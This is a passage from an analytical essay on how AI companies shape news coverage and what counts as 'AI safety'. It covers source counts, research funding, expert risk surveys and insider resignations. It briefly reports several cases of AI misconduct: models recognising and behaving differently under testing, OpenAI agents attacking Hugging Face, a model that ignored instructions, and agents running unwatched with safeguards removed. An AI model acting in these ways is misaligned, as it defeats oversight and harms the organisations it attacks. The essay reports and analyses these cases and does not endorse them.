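Industry's share looks smallest when researchers count journalists as speakers too. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) covers 1,588 newspaper articles published in the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland between November 2020 and November 2022. Coders recorded who put forward each interpretation of AI. Journalists supplied 62.6% of the interpretations, business 13.4%, scientists 11.5% and politicians 3.2%. Excluding those from journalists, business supplied about 36%, close to the British figure from 2018.

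When Zai and colleagues used software to identify the speakers, politicians came first with 32.8%, and journalists fell to 14.6%. The software picked out people who were the grammatical subject of a sentence, whether or not they were expressing a view, so it could count a president who merely signs a bill as a speaker. This is a good reason to check the method before quoting any of these percentages.

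### Does quoting the companies make coverage kinder?

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded whether each article emphasised AI's benefits or its costs, and whom it cited. Of the 208 articles, 155 cited someone from a company and only eight cited an activist. Still, the coverage was fairly cautious. Benefits dominated in 46% of articles and costs in 37%, and complaints that AI had fallen short of its promises were more common than grand predictions.

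Articles were much more positive when they cited only people with a stake in the product under discussion, meaning its sellers and developers, including university researchers who were building it. Benefits dominated in 71% of these 52 articles, compared with 46% of articles that also cited other people and 12% of articles that cited nobody with a stake.

This doesn't prove that developers persuaded reporters to write favourably. A reporter writing a short item about a clever new product might call only its maker, and would probably have been positive anyway, while one investigating a failure has more reason to look for critics. The newspaper matters too, since benefits dominated in 58% of the Wall Street Journal's articles but only 29% of the Washington Post's.

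All of those articles came out before ChatGPT. *Less hype, more drama*, a University of Manchester study of three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, continued until September 2023 and also found more critical reporting than people had assumed.

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared the morals of 8,924 news articles about AI, published from January 2022 to September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used two language models to identify the moral of each article. North American articles tended to have morals about risk, greed and scepticism, while those from the other regions were more often about progress and cooperation.

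North American coverage of AI is more cautionary than coverage elsewhere, but this is weak evidence against the idea that companies control it, because most of the difference has little to do with AI. Piper and Pearman estimated that 33.1% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. Among 4,000 articles that turned up in the same search but weren't mainly about AI, 40.8% of the North American ones were negative, so North American outlets were less negative about AI than about other subjects. Adjusting for negative tone reduced the regional gap in cautionary lessons from 15.1 percentage points to 5. Piper and Pearman didn't record who was quoted, so their data can't show whether industry sources explain the milder coverage of AI.

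CARMA's figures suggest that executives can stay prominent while coverage of their products becomes more negative. Between 2025 and the first half of 2026, positive coverage fell from 57% to 47% and negative coverage rose from 13% to 28%, but executives' share of the commentary apparently hardly changed. The 2026 count covered more countries, which might explain some of the shift.

### How companies become the default source

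Reporters need events to write about, and a company can create one by launching a product. It chooses the day, prepares the material and makes its executives available. Few outsiders have used the product by then, so independent experts often have little information beyond what the company has published. CARMA found that positive coverage in 2025 rose around model launches, big conferences and investment announcements, but wasn't sustained between them.

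Newsrooms have also become less able to challenge companies' claims. Brennen pointed out in 2018 that AI coverage was growing while news organisations were cutting specialist science and technology reporting. A general reporter with an afternoon to write up a launch is less likely than a specialist to know who could contradict the company.

Executives' essays work in a similar way. When Amodei published his call for slower progress in September, he gave newsrooms something to quote without having to face an interviewer's awkward questions. Three rivals endorsed the call that day, which was also news. Critics such as Karpf and Sacks responded, but to proposals that Amodei had chosen. Podcasts also let executives speak at length, and Sanchis describes them as an increasingly important outlet for chief executives with favourable things to say about AI.

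Exclusive access is harder to study. Axios could report that chief executives privately feared a "ban AI" movement only because the executives talked to its reporters. Readers learned something useful, and the executives got to explain their worries without being named. Reporters who rely on such conversations have a reason to stay on good terms with their sources. It is hard to know how often this softens a story, because a softened story looks like any other. Access to unhappy employees can instead make coverage more critical.

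Companies also get attention through their disputes. In *Corporate Media Covers AI as a Contest of Elites* (2026), Andy Lee Roth of the media watchdog Project Censored looked at 104 articles in major American newspapers about Elon Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit against OpenAI. He complains that they dwelt on the personalities, rivalry and even the clothes of Musk and Altman, and almost never on how AI is shifting power in society. Roth selects examples rather than counting sources, and the newspapers had some excuse, because the judge had told Musk's lawyers that the trial was not about AI's safety risks. But his complaint is plausible, since a dispute between two famous executives will produce a lot of coverage of them, whoever wins.

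Anthropic's share of coverage of AI companies similarly rose from 4% in 2025 to 17% in the first half of 2026. Sanchis attributes this to the company's clashes with the US government over export controls and military AI. Anthropic had been talking about safety for years, with much less effect on its coverage.

AI companies also pay some publishers for the right to use their articles, which gives those publishers a reason to want good relations with the companies. Grants to journalists raise similar questions about outside money. Ownership can give a company more direct influence. OpenAI has reportedly bought TBPN, an online talk show about technology. Owning a show would let a company choose its hosts and guests. This could influence coverage in a way that would not show up in counts of sources, because a researcher might well classify the hosts as journalists.

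But many publishers have commercial reasons to be hostile to AI companies. In June 2026 Sulzberger, the publisher of the New York Times, attacked them in a speech to news executives, *AI, journalism and the uncertain future of the public square*. According to The Nation (2026), he argued that big technology companies are stealing the news media's property and undermining democracy, and that news organisations must resist together. The article described how little reaction the speech got as surprising, given that the audience had a commercial interest in his cause. The New York Times is the newspaper with the highest measured share of industry quotations, and its publisher is campaigning against some of the companies it quotes.

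### What a count of quotations cannot show

Suppose a newspaper reports that a company released a chatbot after its testers had warned that the chatbot helped fraudsters. The article contains nine quotations. Four come from the chief executive, who praises the company's safeguards, and two from a spokesperson, who denies the allegations. A professor, a regulator and a victim of fraud are quoted once each. After each of the chief executive's assurances, the reporter cites an internal document that contradicts it. In the headline, the newspaper accuses the company of putting sales before safety.

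Suppose also that the article offers ten interpretations of what happened: six in the reporter's own words, two from the company, one from the professor and one from the regulator. Industry's share then depends on the method of counting:

| What the researcher counts | Industry's share |
|---|---|
| Quotations | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| Different people quoted | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Articles quoting anyone from industry | 1 of 1 (100%) |
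| Interpretations, including the reporter's | 2 of 10 (20%) |

The table doesn't show whether a company hated an article. A hostile investigation can easily raise industry's share of the quotations, because a fair reporter gives the company a chance to answer, and more accusations need more answers.

This happens in real newspapers too. Vicsek and colleagues found that costs dominated in 21% of the articles that cited only sources with a stake in the product. They read these articles closely and found that the journalists had added their own criticism. This was true of 38% of such articles in the New York Times but only 7% in the Wall Street Journal. There were only 52 articles across three newspapers, so these percentages rest on very few cases.

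Counting quotations can also understate the companies' influence. An article that quotes nobody from a company may still take its subject and most of its facts from a press release. A professor may look independent but be trying to raise money for the product under discussion. Barakat also noticed that the Times called people in industry "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", and that one article mentioned the warnings of civil society groups and academics without naming any. Readers would probably take the named experts more seriously, even if each side were quoted equally often.

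It is also unclear what share industry should have, since a story about a new model should presumably quote the people who built it. A comparison with other technologies would help. Zai and colleagues mention that scientists have been prominent in coverage of nanotechnology. If reporters quote AI companies much more than they quote drug or energy companies in similar stories, that would be better evidence of a problem than any percentage for AI alone.

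### News about AI and news about AI risk

Almost all of these studies are about AI in general. The British articles from 2018 included pieces about running shoes and sex robots. Vicsek and colleagues found that only a few of their 208 articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and only five mentioned massive job losses. The 67% figure from the New York Times therefore isn't enough to show that companies dominate the discussion of AI's dangers, because many of those quotations may have been about products, lawsuits or investments.

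The studies of risk coverage examine which risks appear, not who describes them. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, started from 31,252 articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to identify negative effects of AI and sort them into categories. Socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common. In the United States, left-leaning outlets also stressed these risks most, while right-leaning outlets gave more attention to malicious actors and misuse. The sample leaves out articles behind paywalls, so it may not represent newspapers such as the Times.

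CARMA's figures for early 2026 support the same conclusion. Ethical concerns made up 32% of the objections to AI in the news, followed by job losses at 13%, monopoly power at 9%, and military use and privacy at 8% each. Existential risk had no category of its own, so the ethics figure may include some of it. But neither study offers much evidence that talk of extinction had pushed present harms out of the news.

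The studies of sources give much better support to the older complaint that companies use the news to talk up what AI can do. Nielsen's summary of the research mentions one writer who has documented journalism that plays up extinction and diverts attention from current problems, but concludes that coverage overall has been led by industry and generally positive. He cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found favourable judgements of AI and an emphasis on its economic effects. Promoting AI in this way is a form of influence, but it is close to the opposite of frightening people.

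This may have begun to change in 2026. Amodei, who warns about catastrophic risks more than most of his rivals, went from 4% of the coverage of leading AI executives in 2025 to 17% in the first half of 2026, behind only Musk and Altman. CARMA's count ended in June, nearly three months before he published his essay on slowing down.

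## Do companies decide which risks count as AI safety?

Reporters get many of their facts about AI from researchers. Companies could therefore influence the public debate, even when nobody quotes them, by affecting what researchers study and which research counts as "AI safety".

People use the term "AI safety" in at least two ways. In the narrow sense, it is technical work on keeping AI models under control and stopping criminals or terrorists from misusing them. In the broad sense, it is any work that finds or reduces harm from AI, including harm from products already on sale. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) uses the broad sense, so it counts research on biased hiring tools as well as research on deceptive models. The MIT AI Risk Repository is broader still, sorting 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 categories, which include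 unemployment and pollution. Safety researchers cover most of the subject as narrowly defined, but their work leaves large gaps when compared with MIT's list.

### How the companies use the word

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each site for seven words, including "safety", "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and took the top 25 relevant results per site. They then used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of whom the language presents as an authority and whom it makes responsible. Two of them developed labels for recurring ideas by testing them on samples, and one of them labelled every document.

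The companies used "safety" to cover more than extinction. Google wrote about biased and false output as well as AI systems that deliberately get around safeguards. Anthropic wrote about biological weapons and about chatbots that flatter their users. De and colleagues were more struck by how the companies assigned responsibility. In the documents, the companies describe safety as a duty they share with users, governments and civil society, but rarely make clear who would face consequences when someone is harmed. They put their own committees and tests at the centre, and ask for restrained regulation. Anthropic wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible", and Google advised governments not to change liability law until research had shown that existing law was failing.

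The companies also compared AI to nuclear power and aviation. De and colleagues think such comparisons make the companies look like the natural managers of a dangerous technology. But the comparisons could just as easily support strict outside control, since governments inspect nuclear plants and can ground aircraft. Google also conceded that it would be "undemocratic" to let companies alone set standards for the most contentious uses of AI. De and colleagues interpret this as a way to reinforce Google's authority over everything else. They may be right, but if a concession and a refusal both count as claims to authority, it is hard to say what Google could have written that would be evidence against the theory.

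De and colleagues acknowledge that their readings are interpretive and don't generalise. Their study has two further problems. They searched for "responsibility" and "accountability", so it isn't surprising that these were major themes. They also had no comparison group, and charities and government departments probably spread responsibility around in their documents too.

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted words in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 of them (3.8%) used "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those did so just once. The article that used such words most announced the appointment of a compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included one of them. In the 2024 articles, "safe" and its variants appeared 687 times, "risk" 386 times and "ethics" seven times. OpenAI's research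 papers mentioned ethics more often, in 31 of 180, and two of the three papers that used the word most had outside co-authors.

Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety and increasingly left out the vocabulary of ethics. Their table doesn't really support the second claim. The articles on OpenAI's website didn't mention ethics from 2015 to 2018 and mentioned it most in 2024, so OpenAI never had much of that vocabulary to leave out. Meanwhile, talk of safety and risk grew enormously, perhaps partly because the company was publishing more.

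Words are also a poor guide to topics. In the same table, "policy" jumps to 143 mentions in 2017, but the word there refers to the rule by which a machine learning system chooses its actions, not to government policy. An article about racial bias might never use the word "ethics". In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the technical documents for seven families of models, including OpenAI's, and found that discrimination and hate speech had been a main concern since the first chatbots. OpenAI clearly prefers the word "safety", but this doesn't tell us much about which harms it takes seriously.

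### Who does the research

Strauss and colleagues provide better evidence, because they looked at what researchers published. They compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). They searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, for papers whose title or abstract included terms such as "language model" or "GPT". The catalogue had nothing from Anthropic, so they added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. This gave them 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025. To find the ones on safety and reliability, they ran a keyword search and then used one of OpenAI's models to check the results, which left 1,178 papers.

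Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half a paper and half of its citations. Across all generative AI research, the companies had 1,527 papers and 119,845 citations, an average of 78 per paper. The universities had more papers, 3,578, but fewer citations, 78,858, an average of 22 per paper. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. These figures understate OpenAI's total because the data omit one of its papers, which has about 13,000 citations.

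Company research is much more influential per paper, but the universities produced more safety papers, 438 to the companies' 255 after credit is divided. Citations also measure how widely a method is used as much as agreement about priorities. If a company invents a good way to train chatbots, people who train chatbots may cite its paper even if they think the company focuses on the wrong risks.

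The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend, and about testing. Academics did much more of the influential work on ethics and bias. To find out who was studying harm from products in use, Strauss and colleagues searched all the generative AI papers for words connected with eight topics. They found 67 company papers and 217 academic ones, or 4% and 6% of each group's output. Dividing their count for each topic by each group's total shows where the difference comes from:

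| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Auditing and disclosure | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
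| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

This doesn't fit well with a simple theory of capture, in which companies avoid embarrassing topics and independent academics pursue them, because the academics neglected these topics almost as much. Most of the gap between the two groups comes from medicine and misinformation, and the gap in medicine may only reflect that several of these universities have medical schools. The two groups published at about the same very low rate on persuasion, auditing and copyright, where a company might have the most to hide. The companies did proportionally more work than the universities on factual and coding errors, which does fit a commercial explanation, because customers notice such errors.

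The figures probably overstate how much research both groups do on these harms. Any paper with "financial" in its abstract counted towards finance, even if it had nothing to do with harm. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones were about safety or reliability. But a keyword search also misses papers that describe a harm in other words, and six elite American universities may not be typical of academia.

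### Risks that fall between fields

Chalkidis and Søgaard searched about 18,000 papers from the leading AI conferences of 2025 for research on chatbot addiction and deskilling, which is when people lose abilities because they let AI do the work. More than 2,000 papers concerned AI safety, but only ten dealt with effects on thinking or mental health. Two of the ten were about addiction, and none were about deskilling.

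Some evidence suggests that these harms are real. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite a study in which doctors performed substantially worse after getting used to AI assistance in colonoscopies. In another study, by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, and those who spent more time on it were lonelier and more emotionally dependent. Lonely people may use ChatGPT more, so this doesn't prove that it made them lonely.

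But the existence of these studies also weakens the charge of neglect. Doctors, psychologists and education researchers are studying deskilling and publishing in their own journals, and a colonoscopy trial would not normally appear at a machine learning conference anyway. However, the engineers who could change the products may never read those journals. OpenAI's part in the loneliness study also shows that a company will sometimes help investigate an unflattering subject.

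Employment has a similar problem. In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue that the greatest immediate risk from AI may be the damage to people's working lives, and that safety researchers concentrate on misuse and existential risk instead. They draw heavily on economists, who are clearly studying jobs already, but they want AI researchers to treat employment as part of safety too. That would presumably affect what the researchers build and test. Whether to call employment a safety issue is partly a matter of taste, but it matters more if a law or a grant is written in terms of "safety".

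### How companies might influence academics

One could reply to the 4% and 6% figures that companies have influenced universities too. Chalkidis and Søgaard say that academia is "tailing" industry. They give this as one of five possible reasons for the neglect of mental health, and admit that the list is based heavily on their own perception. The other four are the need to comply with existing regulations, companies' commercial incentives, and two that would exist without corporate influence: the difficulty of measuring slow psychological harm, and academics' preference for problems that lead quickly to a publication.

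The best argument that companies influence which risks count as AI safety is that they have data outsiders mostly lack. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot makes lonely people more dependent on it needs months of conversations and some information about the users. Strauss and colleagues say that outsiders must make do with a few collections of old chat logs, or wait until something goes wrong and reaches the press. But a researcher who wants to know whether someone can trick the chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon only needs an account. Academics may therefore drift towards the second kind of question even if nobody at the company prefers it.

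Companies have some reason to avoid detailed records, which could reveal bias or manipulation and become evidence in a lawsuit. Their own research can also have gaps. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to study how people use its models while protecting their privacy, but Strauss and colleagues point out that it covered only people using Anthropic's own app, not businesses that build products on its models.

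Few universities can afford the computing power to train a model as large as the companies' best, so academics mostly study models that others have built and released. By then the company has chosen which tests to run and published the first results, and academics often respond by checking or improving on that work. They also can't see earlier versions, so they don't know which faults the company fixed before release and which it noticed but left alone.

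Companies may also influence academics' choice of subject through hiring. A doctoral student who hopes for a job at a frontier company has good reason to choose a subject the company hires for. Strauss and colleagues note that academics constantly move to company laboratories and back, but found surprisingly few papers written jointly by academics and company researchers. Any influence companies have on academics therefore probably doesn't come mainly from joint projects.

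When academics work with a company, they often need its approval to publish the results. Companies can also hold back their own research. Google DeepMind's recorded output of publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that the company may have cut back deliberately to protect itself from competitors. Recorded output from Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Washington also fell in that period, so some of the decline might have another cause, such as delays in adding papers to the catalogue.

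Grants are the hardest case to classify, because companies pay for some outside research but much of the money for work on existential risk comes from philanthropists. Strauss and colleagues blame the narrowness of safety research on ideology as well as commerce. They trace alignment research to philosophers and writers who worried about existential risk, and say that these ideas spread first through the companies and later to academic centres such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. If so, some of what looks like company control comes from ideas that are older than the companies. Safety research could still be too narrow, but telling universities to refuse company money wouldn't fix that.

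### Does company money change the results?

The funding effect is funding's influence on what researchers conclude, as distinct from which questions they ask. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where people have studied it for decades.

In 2017, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by the international medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, we would expect about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies to do so. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate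 in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. It couldn't tell whether sponsored studies reported side effects more favourably, because only four papers covered this and the confidence interval was wide (0.64 to 2.93).

Sponsored studies did as well as other studies on most standard checks of research quality, and better at keeping participants and researchers from knowing who had received which treatment. The bias probably enters in ways that these checks miss, for example if a company tests its drug against a weak competitor. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed less often with their results, which suggests that some of the bias is in how the studies are written up.

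More recent trials show a similar pattern. According to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92% of trials funded only by industry had results that favoured the sponsor, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. But this may be because companies spend their own money on the drugs most likely to work.

Independent researchers have biases too. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* examined animal experiments. Conclusions favoured the drug in 18 of 19 studies with industry money and 21 of 28 without it, but the studies without industry money reported larger benefits. This may be because a dramatic result helps an academic's career, while a company that is about to pay for human trials wants to know whether the drug works.

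The general lesson applies to AI. People who work for a company can choose the test, the comparison and the wording, and may do so without any dishonesty. The problem could be worse in AI, because much of the research on a company's models comes from its own employees rather than from academics it sponsors.

The figure of 1.27 from medical research doesn't apply to AI research. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that medical researchers can measure how funding affects results because most trials declare their funding and many are similar enough to combine. AI researchers test different models in different ways, and outsiders usually can't test a model before its release.

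It is also less clear what an AI company would want to find. A drug company wants its drug to work. If Anthropic publishes a paper showing that its model deceived people in a test, the paper might put off customers, but it might also improve the company's reputation for honesty or support a law the company wants. A researcher would have to decide which results count as favourable before counting them. Strauss and colleagues compared topics, not conclusions, so their data can't show a funding effect. A good test would give company employees and outsiders the same model and questions, and have both groups commit to their methods in advance.

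### What outsiders worry about

If companies have distorted the idea of safety, people who don't work for them might have quite different priorities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 risks on MIT's list. Of the 227 who gave their type of employer, only nine (4%) worked at a frontier AI company, while 102 worked at a university. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers.

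Experts estimated how much harm each risk would do over the next five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were. The five risks rated most severe were dangerous capabilities (such as deception or the ability to design weapons), competitive races between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information. Their average scores ranged from 3.44 to 3.49 out of five, so their order means very little. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, but a catastrophe could mean $100 billion in losses or a million deaths, so the figure isn't comparable to other surveys' estimates of the chance of human extinction.

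Saeri and colleagues also asked all respondents to pick the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%).

A panel made up almost entirely of outsiders partly supports the companies' priorities. It ranked weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities at or near the top, and these risks also feature heavily in the companies' documents and tests. The panel's rankings give only limited support to Chalkidis and Søgaard, because overreliance on AI came eighth among people's concerns but 20th for severity. However, a five-year forecast might understate a harm as gradual as deskilling, and the severity scale had no column for lost skills.

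The biggest difference is over the concentration of power, a risk that involves the companies themselves because it includes power concentrated in the owners of powerful AI. Experts ranked it among the worst risks on both measures, but it isn't among the risks that De and colleagues describe in the companies' documents. The race between developers is less of an omission, since Amodei's call to slow down addressed it. Narrow definitions of safety leave out unemployment and environmental harm, but both were among the five risks that experts thought had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe even after cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The other three were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the concentration of power.

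The experts also disagreed with the companies about who should act. They gave most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI, and at most a moderate share to users and the public. In their documents, the companies agree with the experts about governments but put rather more emphasis on what users should do.

These experts were not a random sample. Many volunteered or joined through colleagues, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to take part. They rated severity only for risks they claimed to know about, and 120 claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities but only 34 in environmental harm. Some belonged to organisations that campaign on existential risk, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An Australian bank paid for the study and reviewed its design, although Saeri and colleagues say it didn't influence the analysis.

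As with the later surveys of AI researchers, the companies' own warnings might explain some of the agreement about weapons and cyberattacks. The companies are much less likely to have taught these experts to worry about powerful AI companies.

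## What do company insiders know that outsiders do not?

Nearly all the experts in that risk survey had to judge the companies from outside. Insiders can report things nobody else could find out, but many own shares in the company, and many took the job because they already thought AI was important. How far to trust them depends partly on the subject.

### What insiders can see

Employees see models that the company has not released, including some it never will. OpenAI cancelled the launch of a model called Astra 6.1 because it was unreliable and often ignored instructions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Outsiders had no chance to test it. Employees also work with unreleased models every day and notice odd behaviour. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said in Axios' *Anthropic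 whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that models recognise when someone is testing them, and that this is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Outside testers need to know this because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards.

Insiders also hear about accidents first. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company spent months reviewing what its agents had done and notifying the organisations they had affected, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The employees who reviewed the agents' activity presumably learned of some intrusions before the victims did.

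Insiders can also see how a company makes safety decisions when it is in a hurry. Outsiders can read a published policy on which tests a model should pass before launch, but only people at the company know whether someone asked for two more weeks of testing and what answer they got.

Insiders also know what their colleagues say in private. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he hears the same people "express fear privately". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* also quotes Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising very capable models, as saying that more senior employees are generally more concerned. This is good evidence against the theory that the warnings are advertising. Executives who exaggerated the danger to impress investors should be calmer in private, and Coxon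 reports the opposite. Axios reporters talked to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly worried, though a conversation with a reporter isn't entirely private.

### Why this helps less with forecasts

All of this knowledge concerns the present or the recent past. A forecast that AI will kill everyone depends on how capable future models become, whether today's methods of controlling them keep working, and how rival companies and governments react. Employees haven't seen any of these. Someone who has used the next model does have a head start on what the public will soon be able to do with AI, but probably only by months.

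Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's resignation by estimating a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that this was a personal estimate, not a company forecast, and that nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented event. Many serious researchers put it far lower, and others put it higher, including Yoshua Bengio, who doesn't work at a frontier company and has publicly estimated a 20% chance of catastrophe. So an outsider could easily have arrived at Hubinger's number.

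In the same post, though, Hubinger wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to find one. He was describing the current state of work he helps run. An outsider might have suspected this but couldn't have said it with the same authority, and it is hard to see why a company about to sell shares would want him to say it. His description of Anthropic's progress is much better evidence than his percentage, which got a lot of attention.

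### Resignations and letters from 2024 to 2026

Until 2024, the silence of former OpenAI employees was weak evidence that they were content. The company asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that the law gave him little protection and that OpenAI backed down because of press coverage. A departing employee with less money or less press attention might well have signed.

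In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signers objected to broad secrecy terms that "block us from voicing our concerns". They added that the usual whistleblower laws did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Because the complaint was about employees' freedom to speak, outsiders could assess it without knowing whether the employees were right about AI.

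In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned with a letter warning that the "world is in peril". Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* reports that he blamed a series of connected crises, only one of them AI, and that he planned to pursue a poetry degree. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The passages Global News quotes don't show whether he meant a serious failure at Anthropic or the ordinary compromises of any job.

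Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in the same week and was much more specific. In an essay for the New York Times, she objected to OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. People tell chatbots about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, she argued, and advertising built on those conversations could manipulate them in ways that nobody yet knows how to prevent. Readers could judge this argument without trusting her, because the advertisements were public. They needed her testimony only for the claim that OpenAI seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer. Her essay also shows that insiders warn about present harms as well as extinction.

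*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter calling for slower development, was published in July with more than 1,100 signatures. The word "pacing" also seems to have come from staff. NPR describes a letter by Jasmine Wang, then a program manager on OpenAI's safety team, and two colleagues, which says that Wang coined it. If that is right, the chief executives who talked about pacing in September were using an employee's term, which complicates the idea that the companies' leaders choose how people discuss the risk. Curi concluded that some researchers had become nearly as influential as Sam Altman or Dario Amodei in setting the terms of the debate.

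### The Coxon case

Coxon, 27, announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then, for only four months, at Anthropic. According to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, helped by existing alarm about the Hugging Face attack.

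He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, that both were racing towards AI that improves itself, and that the people building it "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to The Next Web, he said the companies' safety work could not cope with the competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

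Coxon accused Anthropic of taking part in a dangerous race, but he told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He worried that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models. He also thought that people at the company were sometimes excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this helped them justify pressing ahead.

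Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon while still working at Anthropic. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that sources told the news site Semafor that Coxon's resignation was the main motive for an AI safety bill that three senators from both parties were negotiating. The speaker of New York's city council asked him to testify at a hearing on 5 October alongside representatives of the big AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

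Some journalists were less impressed. In a commentary for Fortune, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon offered no proof and no examples that regulators could act on, such as a project to shut down, a leader who had ignored warnings or a law to pass. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on anyone, because he had revealed nothing non-public about either company's practices. The journalist Taylor Lorenz thought that such vague alarm would lead to "terrible policy".

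The post does contain little that anyone could check. Forlini also wanted screenshots and emails, but an employee who publishes those may be breaking a confidentiality agreement and risking a lawsuit. Forlini suggests that the vagueness might make it easier for other employees to speak without feeling that they must first prove a case.

Cal Newport, the computer scientist who considers superintelligence a fairy tale, objects for a different reason in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He argues that the Anthropic employees were describing only one narrow type of AI agent. An agent is an ordinary program that sends a language model its goal and current situation, carries out whatever the model suggests, and repeats. Millions of programmers use such agents without incident. In Newport's account, the alarming ones have hacking tools, a model with its safeguards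 removed, few limits on what they may do, and permission to run for days with nobody watching. He says that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing these with almost no loss of revenue, and he guesses that they continue because they regard superintelligence as a kind of salvation.

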